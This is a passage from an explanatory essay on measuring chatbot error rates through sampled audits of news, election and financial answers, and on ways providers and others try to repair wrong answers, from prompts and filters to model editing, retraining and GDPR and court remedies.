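If the true error rate is e and the auditor grades n randomly chosen answers, her estimate will vary from one sample to another with a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/n). About 95 percent of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard deviations of the true rate. To estimate a 5 percent error rate to within one percentage point, she therefore needs

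1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / n) = 0.01,

which gives n ≈ 1,825. Halving the margin to half a point takes four times as many answers, about 7,300. The number hardly depends on how many answers the chatbot has given in total, so 1,825 are enough whether it has answered a million questions or a billion.

Very low error rates are much harder to establish. If a chatbot makes errors at rate e, an auditor must check about 3/e answers to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one error. Conversely, if she finds no errors in n answers, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred answers without an error show only that the rate is probably below 3 percent. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, she needs about 30,000 answers without an error, or about 47,000 if one is wrong.

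Generating 30,000 answers takes little effort, but checking them at ten minutes each would take one person 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. The provider may well have changed the chatbot by then.

These formulas account only for chance variation between samples, and they assume that the auditor sampled at random from the answers she wants to describe. If she took all her questions from a bar exam, a million answers would give her a very precise error rate for bar exam questions, but she would learn little about how often the chatbot gets children's drug doses wrong.

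### Why repeated runs count for less

An auditor can also enlarge her sample by running the same questions several times, but answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. The correlation ρ measures this tendency. At ρ = 0, one wrong answer says nothing about the next run of that question, and at ρ = 1, all runs of a question are right or all are wrong. With m runs of each question, N answers are worth only

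N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 5.5, so 1,000 answers are worth about 182.

| Questions | Runs of each | Total answers | Worth in independent answers, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |

At that correlation, answers to 100 questions can never give more information about the average error rate than 200 independent answers would, even with a million runs. An auditor who only wants that average should ask as many different questions as possible, once each, because unusually bad answers to some questions will tend to offset unusually good answers to others.

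Measuring consistency still requires repeated runs, and consistency can matter when choosing between products. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models whose average success across reworded questions differed by at most 2 percentage points. In 53 percent of the pairs, one model was better if one success in five attempts was enough, and the other was better if all five had to succeed. The second measure is the relevant one for a drug dose that five doctors will look up separately.

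### Who grades, and by what standard

Graders make mistakes too, and their mistakes matter most when the chatbot's errors are rare. Suppose 1 percent of the answers are wrong, and a grader catches 95 percent of the wrong answers but also marks 2 percent of the right ones as wrong. She will report an error rate of about 2.9 percent, nearly three times the true rate. A larger sample doesn't help, because she will make the same kinds of mistakes in it. To correct for this, the auditor has to measure the grader's accuracy, for instance by asking specialists to recheck a random selection of answers, including some that the grader passed.

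Two careful graders may disagree because the standard is unclear. If an answer gives the right dose of hydromorphone but leaves out how often a patient can take it, one grader may call it correct and another dangerously incomplete. Refusals are also hard to grade. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system recognizes that it lacks support for a conclusion and declines to give one. If an auditor counts every refusal as an error, a chatbot that guesses will score better than one that declines to answer when it lacks support.

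Three recent audits of chatbot answers about news, elections and money used quite different standards, and their headline figures make sense only with those standards in mind.

### News answers

For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster asked 30 questions based on real search queries, such as "How did the recent LA fires start?", and most translated them into their own language. Then 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions without knowing which assistant had written them. Some also graded answers to extra questions about their own countries.

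The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45 percent of the answers. An issue could be a false statement, missing context, an opinion presented as fact, or a source that didn't support the claim, so this figure is not the share of answers that were false. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 percent, and 20 percent of answers had significant problems of accuracy, including misquotation. In late May 2025, for instance, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each gave at least one broadcaster an answer naming Francis as the current pope, though he had died in April. Copilot's answer even included the date of his death.

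The ranking of the assistants also depends on the standard used to judge them. Gemini had significant issues in 76 percent of its answers, about twice the share of any other assistant, because of its poor sourcing. But it did best on factual accuracy, excluding quotations. The journalists found significant inaccuracies in 14 percent of Gemini's answers and 20 percent of ChatGPT's.

Two features of the test were unrealistic. Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few people would do. Many of the broadcasters normally try to block AI assistants from their websites but lifted those blocks for the test, so the assistants had better access to news than usual.

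Each broadcaster ran each question once per assistant. A bigger statistical weakness is that the 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, or about 90 answers per question, and some questions led to significant issues far more often than others. Excluding sourcing issues, 48 percent of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If the correlation between answers to the same question were only 0.05, the full set would give an estimate about as precise as one from 500 independent answers. The margin of error on the 45 percent figure would then be more than 4 percentage points instead of about 2.

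Project teams at the broadcasters checked that the evidence supported every significant issue the journalists had reported. This is a good way to remove false alarms, but it is less likely to find errors that a journalist missed, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

The EBU also compared the BBC's results with those from an earlier BBC study, which used answers from December 2024. The share of answers with a significant issue had fallen from 51 to 37 percent. With 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second, chance is unlikely to explain that fall, but it could explain the fall in inaccurate answers from 31 to 25 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from easier questions. Because so many broadcasters took part in the second round, the organizers had to choose the questions further in advance, which left less room for the fast-moving stories that assistants handle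 badly. However, the first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, which probably made the improvement look smaller.

### Election answers

De la Fuente and colleagues work with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a nonprofit research group. After consulting current and former election officials, they prepared 15 ordinary questions about voting for each of ten American states. They added five leading questions per state, based on false or misleading claims. In June 2026, they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on. This produced 2,400 answers.

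To grade the ordinary questions, the researchers compiled full reference answers from official sources. A language model compared each chatbot answer with the reference and flagged possible problems, then a team of seven analysts decided the grade. Analysts later regraded 300 of the answers independently to see how consistent the grades were.

Of the English answers to ordinary questions, 71 percent were accurate and complete. Another 16 percent were correct at their core but had an omission that could cause a voter to fail, such as a missing deadline. The remaining 12 percent or so were outdated or wrong. A journalist could fairly report that chatbots fail 29 percent of the time or that they mislead voters 12 percent of the time, depending on whether omissions count as errors.

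In Spanish, only 55 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, 16 points lower than in English. With 900 answers in each language, that gap is far too large to be chance. But graders can be inconsistent between languages, so the analysts took another 300 answers, from the questions where the English and Spanish grades differed most, and reviewed them side by side. Most of the gap came from omissions, although the Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones. The share of answers that were outdated or wrong was also higher in Spanish, at 18 percent compared with 12 percent in English.

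Results for individual models are less certain, because each model answered only 150 ordinary questions per language. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time in English and 82 percent in Spanish, a difference that could be due to chance. It was clearly better than Grok, Sonnet, DeepSeek and Muse Spark, which scored between 61 and 66 percent in English, but those four were too close to rank.

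De la Fuente and colleagues list the single run as a limitation. It affects the averages little but makes individual answers hard to interpret. For example, Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as November 4, 2026, a day late. Without more runs, nobody can tell whether the model often makes this mistake or made it only in those two answers.

Some errors were clearly patterns, because they appeared across models. Arizona gives voters time after an election to confirm a signature that officials could not match. For 2026 the limit is five calendar days, but every model except Gemini gave the old limit of five business days in at least one answer. A voter who relied on the old limit could miss the deadline. An election official who reads about this error can check whether an old page on the state's website is causing it, but could not do that with only an average.

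The models did much better on the leading questions, refuting the false or misleading claim about 90 percent of the time in both languages. A language model graded these answers, and analysts checked a 5 percent sample, which would be about 30 of the 600. They put the grader's accuracy at between 92 and 100 percent. Thirty answers are too few to be sure of that. Even if the analysts had found no mistakes in the sample, the rule of three would only show that the grader was probably wrong less than 10 percent of the time.

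The test also differed from ordinary use. The researchers reached five of the models through an API but typed the questions for Muse Spark into Meta's chatbot by hand, so Muse Spark's results are not directly comparable with the others. The researchers asked no follow-up questions, though real users do, and someone who believes a false claim may keep arguing for it until the chatbot gives in.

### Financial answers

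Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reported that AI models make mistakes on 57 percent of questions about personal finance. Saturn is a British company that sells AI software to financial advisers, so it has a commercial interest in how the public sees general-purpose chatbots. According to Randall's *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (2026), Saturn asked 18 models 121 questions on subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax. It ran each question five times and left one retired model out of the headline figures.

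An answer passed only if it contained every figure, rule, warning and deadline that Saturn required, so a model could get most of the details right and still fail most of the questions. For example, if a question had eight required points and a model included each one 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only 43 percent of the time (0.9⁸). The number of points is invented, but 43 percent was also the average pass rate in Saturn's test.

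The types of failure support this reading. In 18.4 percent of the failures, the answer left out a required figure, limit or deadline, and in another 37.1 percent it was incomplete in some other way. Invented rules made up 6.1 percent of the failures, or about 3.5 percent of all answers, and outdated guidance made up 2.3 percent, or about 1.3 percent of all answers. These figures are still worrying, since people may act on an invented tax rule, but they are far below the 57 percent of answers that failed. Omissions can also be expensive, because someone who learns that a tax allowance exists but not when it expires may lose it.

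Saturn's five runs per question are an advantage over the other two audits, but they add less precision than one might expect from the total of more than 10,000 answers. Each model gave 605 answers to 121 questions. With a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same question, those 605 answers give about as much precision as 200 independent ones. The margin of error on a single model's score is then about 7 points, compared with 4 if all the answers were independent. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61 percent of the time.

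### Old versions, free versions and hard questions

By the time an audit appears, the product has often changed. The EBU tested ChatGPT when its free version ran on GPT-4o, and by the week before publication the default was a version of GPT-5. The EBU wrote in its report that this delay is unavoidable when people have to grade the answers, and that the free products had changed less than the paid ones. Gemini's free version still used the same model. These points are reasonable, but the 45 percent figure still describes four products in the early summer of 2025, and citing it as a fact about chatbots in general is a misuse.

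The EBU tested free versions because they are probably what most people use, and because it believes that accurate news should not depend on the ability to pay. People who pay for better models may also feel that these tests don't apply to them. But in Saturn's tests, which used a strict standard, paid models failed 49 percent of questions, compared with 63 percent for free models.

The objection that auditors pick hard questions applies to some audits more than others. The EBU's organizers started with popular searches and kept the questions that the most broadcasters had covered, without considering difficulty. ISD chose its states partly for recent changes in election law, lawsuits and past controversies. De la Fuente and colleagues say that the results reflect these higher-risk places and not the models' typical performance nationwide. Results still differed widely among these states.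 In Georgia, 7 percent of the answers were outdated or wrong, compared with 28 percent in Ohio.

On average, the models failed 88 percent of Saturn's hard questions, which combined several tax rules with exact figures. Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026) reports that some models failed 99 percent of the time. Removing the hard questions would lower the overall failure rate, but it would still be high, because the models also failed 46 percent of the easiest questions, which covered general financial knowledge and needed no calculation. The strict standard therefore explains the high failure rate better than the difficulty of the questions does.

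### Compared with whom?

Nobody knows how a human financial adviser would do on the same 121 questions under the same rules, so we can't tell from the 57 percent failure rate whether the chatbots did worse than an adviser would. An adviser who answered from memory might also leave out a deadline. Neither the EBU nor ISD compared the chatbots with people, and Randall's account of Saturn's test mentions no human comparison.

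The EBU acknowledges that all news organizations make errors like those it found in the assistants' answers, but says these organizations have robust processes to identify, acknowledge and correct them. This argument concerns correction rather than accuracy, and it is only partly convincing. Readers can point to an error in a published article, but the study of ten American dailies found that newspapers often leave reported errors uncorrected.

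Which?, a British consumer organization, compared its own journalists with five free chatbots on 15 common money questions chosen from search trends. With so few questions, a single answer changes a score by almost 7 points. Journalists who cover personal finance are also a demanding standard, since most people who ask a chatbot about pensions would otherwise have searched the web, asked a relative or done nothing.

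A fair baseline depends on what voters would have found without the chatbot. A voter who searched for Arizona's signature deadline herself might have found the same outdated information as the chatbots. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election officials to check their websites for stale pages and old PDFs, which suggests that official sources also mislead people directly. If half of all voters would have found the wrong deadline on their own, a chatbot that gave the wrong one 40 percent of the time would be a slight improvement.

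An auditor needs a human baseline to show that people would be better off without the chatbot, and none of the three audits can establish that. But ISD didn't need one to show that Spanish speakers get worse answers, and the BBC didn't need one to compare two rounds of its own test.

### A rate without a list

Even a perfect audit can't tell individual users whether the answers they received were wrong. If an auditor grades 1,825 answers and finds an error rate of 5 percent, she has a list of about 91 wrong answers, but she generated them for the test, and no patient or voter relied on them. If the chatbot has given ten million similar answers to the public, about 500,000 of them are wrong, and the audit doesn't identify any of those. A doctor who received a wrong answer about hydromorphone and a colleague who received a correct one would both learn from the results only that their answers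 had about a 5 percent chance of being wrong.

Separate error rates for different kinds of question would help her decide when to open a handbook. But each kind needs its own sample, so covering 20 kinds with 1,825 answers each would require 36,500 answers. Her conversation also has features that none of these kinds include, such as a week of questions about antibiotics.

If Elsevier had commissioned an audit of the Harriet Lane Handbook and announced that one dose in a thousand was wrong, careful doctors might have started to double-check doses, and hospitals could have compared the error rate with those of other handbooks. But nobody could have learned from that rate that page 915 needed a correction sticker.

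## Why a wrong answer is hard to repair

Suppose that a hospital pharmacist sees the per-kilogram dose of hydromorphone on a colleague's screen and recognizes that it is an overdose. She tells the provider, whose engineers run the question a thousand times and get the wrong dose in 3 percent of the answers. She and the provider now agree that the dose is wrong and know roughly how often the error occurs. The provider can't put a correction sticker on a page, as a book publisher can, but it can change the text that goes into the model, the answers that come out, or the model itself.

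### Telling the chatbot

If the doctor tells the chatbot that the dose it gave her is too high, the next answer will probably be right, because the model receives her message along with the question. But her message doesn't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training. If she starts a new conversation, the correction is gone unless the product has saved a note of it, and that note affects only her account.

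A provider may later use her conversation to train a new model. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does this by default, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), an article by the Vienna privacy group noyb. But the conversation contains both the wrong dose and her objection, and developers can't assume she was right, since users sometimes reject correct answers.

### Changing the hidden instructions

The provider can also add a sentence to the hidden instructions, such as "Never give hydromorphone per kilogram to patients weighing 50 kilograms or more." The change takes effect with the next question and covers everyone who uses that product. It doesn't cover products that other businesses have built on the same model with their own instructions.

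An instruction makes the wrong dose less likely but doesn't rule it out. For example, telling three models to rely on the official Scrum Guide did not correct their shared mistake about the Product Owner. An instruction that states the right answer would probably work better than a general reminder, but its wording can matter. *Believe It or Not* (2025) compares ways of making a model accept a new fact, including prompting, for which it reports results from the most effective of the prompts tested.

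Putting one correction in front of every question takes almost no extra computing, but a provider can't handle every known error this way. At 30 tokens each, 100,000 corrections would add three million tokens to every question. The provider could instead store the corrections in a database and add only those that match the question. This would work like an errata list for the chatbot, but it would fail whenever the software didn't match the question to the right entry.

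### Blocking the answer

A filter is a separate program that checks the question or the finished answer and blocks certain content from reaching the user. It can work even if the model keeps producing the error, but someone has to define what to block. A filter that blocked every answer containing "hydromorphone" and "per kilogram" would also block correct answers about smaller children, whom doctors do dose by weight. It would miss a wrong answer that used "mg/kg" instead.

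Filters on people's names can remove even more. In August 2024, Microsoft's Bing Copilot falsely said that Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had committed several crimes he had covered as a court reporter. Magnussen and Böhme, in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, report that the remedy was an output filter that blocked his name completely. This removed every true statement about him along with the false story. They note that readers and potential employers who rely on a chatbot may then miss his work.

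### Correcting the pages it reads

People outside the company that runs a chatbot can't change its instructions or filters, but they can publish the right answer on the web, where any chatbot that searches may find it. This repair is the most like an erratum, because one published correction can help users of many products.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, published a test of this approach in August 2026. From February, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each false claim they were about to debunk. They put the question to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models shortly before publishing the fact check, and again afterwards. Many of the claims were about pictures or videos. For example, most of the models wrongly described an AI-generated image of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane as real.

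Full Fact found 39 major errors in the first five months. Its list has 33 entries, many of which cover several models, from before it published the relevant fact check, and only six from afterwards. In five of those six, at least one model repeated an error that the fact check had corrected. In the sixth, Grok corrected its false claim that Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, had said the UK had "lost its moral compass", but then made a new error by claiming that Mamdani was not the mayor.

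The list suggests that most of the errors went away, although Full Fact gives no total for corrected answers. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture got it right the second time. Some corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that publishing the truth helped.

In other cases the cause is less clear. Other outlets may have debunked the same claims, and Full Fact mentions neither a comparison group of false claims that nobody had debunked nor repeated runs. If a model wrongly calls a picture real in 60 percent of runs, a second try would correct 40 percent of its wrong answers even if nobody had published anything.

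OpenAI and Google objected to the test. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact had used an API instead of ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Both differences could have made the answers worse. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said that its own retest on the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the claims. But Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted it, when the fact checks were already online, so it doesn't show what users would have seen before the fact checks were published. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three Gemini models tested, also made two of the five repeated errors.

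Web search can also bring in pages with false information. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading AI tools repeated false claims about the news 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. It linked the increase to the adoption of live web search. Those products are now old, but chatbots that search the web still have to choose between pages. According to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, models checked claims much better when researchers gave them selected evidence, while built-in web search was not enough.

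The correct hydromorphone dose has been on the web since Elsevier's correction in 2017. A chatbot can still give the incorrect dose, an overdose, if it answers without searching or if its search returns a different page.

### Editing one fact in the model

Researchers have also developed methods, called knowledge editing or model editing, for changing a single fact in a model's weights. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) uses ROME, a well-known method from 2022, to make a model name the Eiffel Tower instead of the Burj Khalifa as the world's tallest building. Researchers often insert false facts like this one because the model is unlikely to give them without the edit. The edit takes four steps.

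1. The researchers write the fact as a sentence with a subject, "the tallest building in the world", and an ending that they want to change, "Burj Khalifa".
2. They run the sentence through the model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which changes as it passes through a series of layers. At one layer, the researchers record the list that represents the subject, k.
3. A grid of weights in that layer, the matrix W, turns k into another list, Wk, and the later layers use this to produce "Burj Khalifa". The researchers search for a different list, v, that makes the later layers produce "Eiffel Tower".
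4. They change W so that it turns k into v.

The simplest formula for the last step is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives Wk + (v − Wk), which equals v. ROME uses a refined version that reduces the effect on lists common in ordinary text.

The formula also shows how the edit affects other questions. For any other list q, the output changes by (v − Wk) multiplied by kᵀq / kᵀk, a number that measures how much q overlaps with k. If a rephrased question has an overlap of 0.9, it gets 90 percent of the change and will probably produce the new answer. An unrelated question with an overlap of 0.02 gets 2 percent, which may have no visible effect, but after a thousand edits such small changes can add up and damage its answer.

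This method is poorly suited to correcting a hydromorphone dose. The right dose depends on the patient's weight and how the patient takes the drug, so it can't be expressed as one subject and one ending. The model also already gives the right dose in 97 percent of runs, so there may be no single false fact to replace.

### Rephrased, related and unrelated questions

Researchers usually judge an edit by three tests. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) illustrates them with an edit that changes a model's answer to the question of which fictional universe Superman belongs to. Efficacy is whether the model gives the new answer to that exact question. Generalization is whether it also gives the new answer when the question is reworded as "In which fictional universe does Superman exist?" Specificity is whether it keeps its old answer to an unrelated question, such as who has hit the most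 home runs in Major League Baseball.

Questions whose answers an edit shouldn't change are a harder test when they are close in topic to the edited fact. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) therefore pairs an edit about Britain's head of state with questions about British geography, currency or history.

All three formulas in the Superman example count only the model's most probable answer. They would not detect the hydromorphone error, because the most probable answer was right before anyone edited the model.

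An edit should also carry over to facts that depend on it. A model edited to say that the Eiffel Tower is the world's tallest building should also say that the tallest building is in France. Early methods did badly at this. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that ROME, one of them, worked well on single facts but averaged less than 50 percent on tests of related ones. The researchers who made the Eiffel Tower edit tried to improve such two-step answers by repeating an edit in several layers of GPT-J, a small model from 2021. They stopped at six layers because the model's language had begun to show clear failures.

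Even a successful edit may only change how a model completes a sentence. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025), researchers edited models and then asked them whether the inserted statement was true, for example that the mother language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux is English. The models' accuracy on these questions differed greatly from their efficacy scores, which measure whether they complete the sentence with the new answer. Some of the gap may arise because judging a statement is a different task from completing a sentence. But a repaired chatbot has to do both, because one doctor may ask for the dose while another asks whether the dose in her notes is correct.

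Recent evidence on whether edits damage models is mixed. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports that two earlier methods, AlphaEdit and RECT, noticeably lowered models' scores on coding and science tests. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text better. With their own method, perplexity rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000, while it rose more with three older methods. The researchers were promoting their own method, so they had an interest in finding faults in the older ones.

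By contrast, *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found no observable loss of general ability on six tests. Unlike most chatbots, those models fill in hidden tokens instead of always writing from left to right. The tests also required only one-token answers, so they wouldn't reveal damage to longer ones.

Editing methods fail in different ways as the number of edits grows. *REPAIR* (2025) compared them on up to 1,000 edits. Ordinary further training worked well for a few facts, but after many edits the models lost other knowledge. GRACE was accurate on the edited questions but generalized poorly. WISE protected unrelated answers but made less accurate edits.

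To teach a model a fact too complicated for one sentence, developers can train it further on documents written for the purpose. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers had a model write academic papers, news articles, textbooks and other kinds of document that supported a new fact. They also put a special marker at the start of each document. Without precautions like this, the trained model tended to mention the new fact in answers to unrelated questions. Such a chatbot might bring up hydromorphone when someone asks about aspirin.

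Most of these experiments use small models whose weights anyone can download, so the results may not hold for the largest commercial models. Only the provider can edit the weights of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A successful edit would affect every product built on that model, including those with their own hidden instructions.

### Unlearning and retraining

Unlearning methods try to remove information from a trained model instead of replacing it. The per-kilogram dose might come from training text that included the misprint in the *Harriet Lane Handbook*, and a developer could try to remove that page's influence. But the model might also make the mistake because so many other children's doses depend on weight. In that case, removing the page's influence wouldn't fix the mistake, and removing the general pattern would damage correct answers.

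A model can also stop giving an answer while still containing the information. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) tests for this by training a small decoder on each layer of an unlearned model and measuring how much of the removed information the decoder can recover. Information left in the model matters most if it is secret. A wrong dose does no harm if it never appears in an answer, although a later change to the model might bring it back.

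The most thorough option is to remove faulty documents from the training data and train a new model. No provider would do this to correct one dose, since training a leading model is slow and very expensive. But providers replace their models regularly and can correct the data each time. Older models may stay in use for a while, as Full Fact's test of three Gemini models illustrates. The new model will also make different mistakes, and some may concern drugs that the old model got right.

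Retraining can't guarantee a correct answer either, since many false statements don't come from a false document. Henrique Fabretti Moraes, a lawyer writing for the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, criticizes treating such errors as "a digital typo". He cites theoretical work suggesting that a language model will always get some questions wrong. Even if that is true, a provider may be able to fix the hydromorphone dose, and thousands of other known errors, without reaching an error rate of zero.

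### A legal right to a correction

Article 16 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the European Union the right to have false information about themselves corrected. Article 15 lets them ask what data a company holds about them and where it came from. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate, and noyb (2025) notes in a complaint against OpenAI that a company must take "every reasonable" step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay.

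These rules are easiest to apply to stored records. If a bank has the wrong date of birth for a customer, an employee can find the entry and change it. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was that person. OpenAI refused his request to correct or erase the date, arguing that it couldn't correct the data. It could block prompts containing his name, but only by also filtering out all other information about him.

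noyb complained to the Austrian data protection authority on April 29, 2024. The authority attempted conciliation in May, and in September it decided that the case was not for Austria alone. The complaint reached a complaint-handling unit of Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025 and was still pending late that year, according to the timeline in noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

noyb's other complaint concerns a much more harmful answer. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer falsely described him as a convicted murderer who had killed two of his sons and tried to kill the third. It also contained true details, including his hometown and the number of his children. When he complained to OpenAI, he received a template reply.

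On March 20, 2025, noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it would give accurate results about him. Deletion would address the error instance by removing one answer, while fine-tuning is supposed to address the error pattern by preventing similar answers.

By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story, because a new version searched the web when someone asked about a person. A reporter who tried the same question got a neutral answer about people called Arve Holmen, according to Neowin's *ChatGPT labels Norwegian man a child murderer, sparking complaint from Noyb*. In a statement reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI said that the complaint concerned an earlier version and that online search had since improved accuracy. The Decoder reported that OpenAI also referred to its Privacy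 Center, where users can ask for corrections or deletions.

noyb replies that hiding false information isn't enough, because the GDPR also applies to data that a company processes internally. It argues that Holmen can't be sure the false output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. This is reasonable if the story is stored in the weights, for instance because OpenAI trained a later model on his conversation. But no news report of the murders existed for the original model to learn from. If the model made up the story by combining his name with the style of crime reports, there may have been no false record to delete, and a retrained model could invent something similar.

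Lawyers also disagree about how the GDPR applies to such fabrications. In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, an October 2026 analysis, Jansen and Per Meyerdierks argue that whether a made-up statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. The story about Holmen was written as fact and included real details about him, so the case for applying the law seems strong.

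Ireland's Data Protection Commission now leads this case too. In November 2026, noyb still listed it as pending, with no new entry since June 2025. The commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a report on five years of supervising AI, has sections on subjects including transparency and the right to object, but none on accuracy or rectification. More than two years after the first complaint, there is still no ruling on what a chatbot provider must do when someone asks for a correction.

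### Eight kinds of false statement about people

Magnussen and Böhme argue that privacy researchers have concentrated on leaks of true information and paid too little attention to false statements. They used incident databases, noyb's complaints and earlier research to classify false statements along eight dimensions, and one statement can be wrong in several of them.

| Dimension | False statement | What is true |
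|---|---|---|
| Fact | Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a convicted murderer | He has no connection with any murder |
| Role | Martin Bernklau committed various crimes | He reported on them |
| Relation | Mark Walters was treasurer of the Second Amendment Foundation | He received an award from it |
| Identity | The actor Michael Jordan was born in Brooklyn | The basketball player of that name was born there |
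| Time | Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | She resigned in February 2023 |
| Location | Barack Obama was born in Kenya | He was born in Hawaii |
| Context | Bob Marley said in an interview that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from one of his songs |
| Inference | Alice is a mother, because she is a woman | She is a woman but not a mother |

Magnussen and Böhme write that developers could use unlearning methods to remove wrong or outdated training data, or to suppress a false statement that someone has reported. They count prompts and filters among these methods. They consider errors of fact and location, and outdated information, relatively easy to handle. Errors in the other dimensions are harder because the underlying information may be correct. Bernklau's name does appear with those crimes, and removing his articles from the training data would remove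 his work along with the error.

Their view of factual errors may be too optimistic, since removing training data doesn't help when the model made up the fact, as it probably did with Holmen. They acknowledge that unlearning in general deletes or suppresses information without replacing it with the correct information. They suggest penalizing false statements about people more heavily in training, or teaching models to decline questions about people who aren't famous. A chatbot that declined to answer would have spared Holmen the false story, but it wouldn't help someone like Bernklau, who wants accurate information about his work to be available.

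### Court orders against public answers

German courts have acted faster than the data protection authorities in cases about false public answers. On September 23, 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the company behind Grok. Grok's public account on X had falsely claimed that taxpayers fund Campact, a campaign organization. The order prohibits xAI from spreading the claim through that account, according to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*. heise online's *LG Hamburg* explains that xAI must ensure Grok no longer makes the claim. OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) summarizes the court's position as holding operators liable for publicly accessible false statements.

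A Munich court went further on May 28, 2026, in a case two publishers brought over Google's AI Overviews. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* reports that the court held Google directly liable for false statements in the summaries and granted an interim injunction. Google had argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges rejected this defense and ordered Google to stop spreading the claims, Connor reported for the broadcaster DW. Google said it would appeal.

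These orders concern what the public can see, so the court doesn't have to decide whether a false statement is stored in the weights. A company could comply with a filter, a new instruction or a different model, and the plaintiffs can check whether the claim appears again. Someone who suspects that a chatbot is repeating a claim to other people in private can only ask it the same question and see whether the claim comes up.

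### Checking that a repair worked

Nicely could test a replacement Pentium by running the divisions that had gone wrong before. The hydromorphone error, however, appeared in only 3 percent of runs before the repair, so one correct answer afterwards is weak evidence that the repair worked. By the rule of three, the error rate could still be almost 3 percent even after 100 correct answers in a row.

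A partial repair can look complete. If it lowers the error rate to 0.5 percent, a tester who runs the question 100 times has a 61 percent chance of seeing no errors (0.995¹⁰⁰), but a million answers would still include about 5,000 overdoses.

Testers can also miss the error by switching off random sampling. The original chatbot then continues with "per dose", the most probable wording, and passes the test without any repair. *Leak@k* (2025) criticizes most evaluations of unlearning for relying on the most probable output, since a supposedly forgotten answer may still appear when someone samples repeatedly. Once sampling produces the first token of that answer, the rest can become much more likely.

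A thorough test would cover different wordings and languages, with and without stored notes like the doctor's. If the provider collected 300 answers for each of 20 wordings in five languages, it would have 30,000 answers to check for one dose. It would also need to ask about other drugs, and about smaller children to check that the repair hadn't removed correct doses per kilogram. Software could do much of the checking, but the provider would have to repeat the test after every update.

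### People who already have the wrong answer

If 10,000 doctors asked about hydromorphone before the repair, about 300 of them received an answer recommending the overdose. The repair changes later answers, but those 300 stay unchanged in the doctors' accounts. Some of the doctors may have copied the dose into their notes or passed it on to a nurse. Holmen's original conversation also remained after ChatGPT stopped repeating the story.

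noyb asked the Norwegian authority to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data and to have everyone who had received the output notified of this. OpenAI would have to search private conversations to find those people, and it couldn't find anyone who had only heard the story from someone else. For hydromorphone, a provider could search its logs for the drug's name and write to the doctors who had asked about it, if it still had the logs and privacy rules allowed the search.

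A public notice would be simpler, but it would have to go to all 10,000 doctors to reach the 300, and the other 9,700 would be checking answers that were right. Still, a doctor who saw the notice and hadn't deleted the conversation could search her history for "hydromorphone" and compare the dose with a handbook.

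## Reporting errors from outside the company

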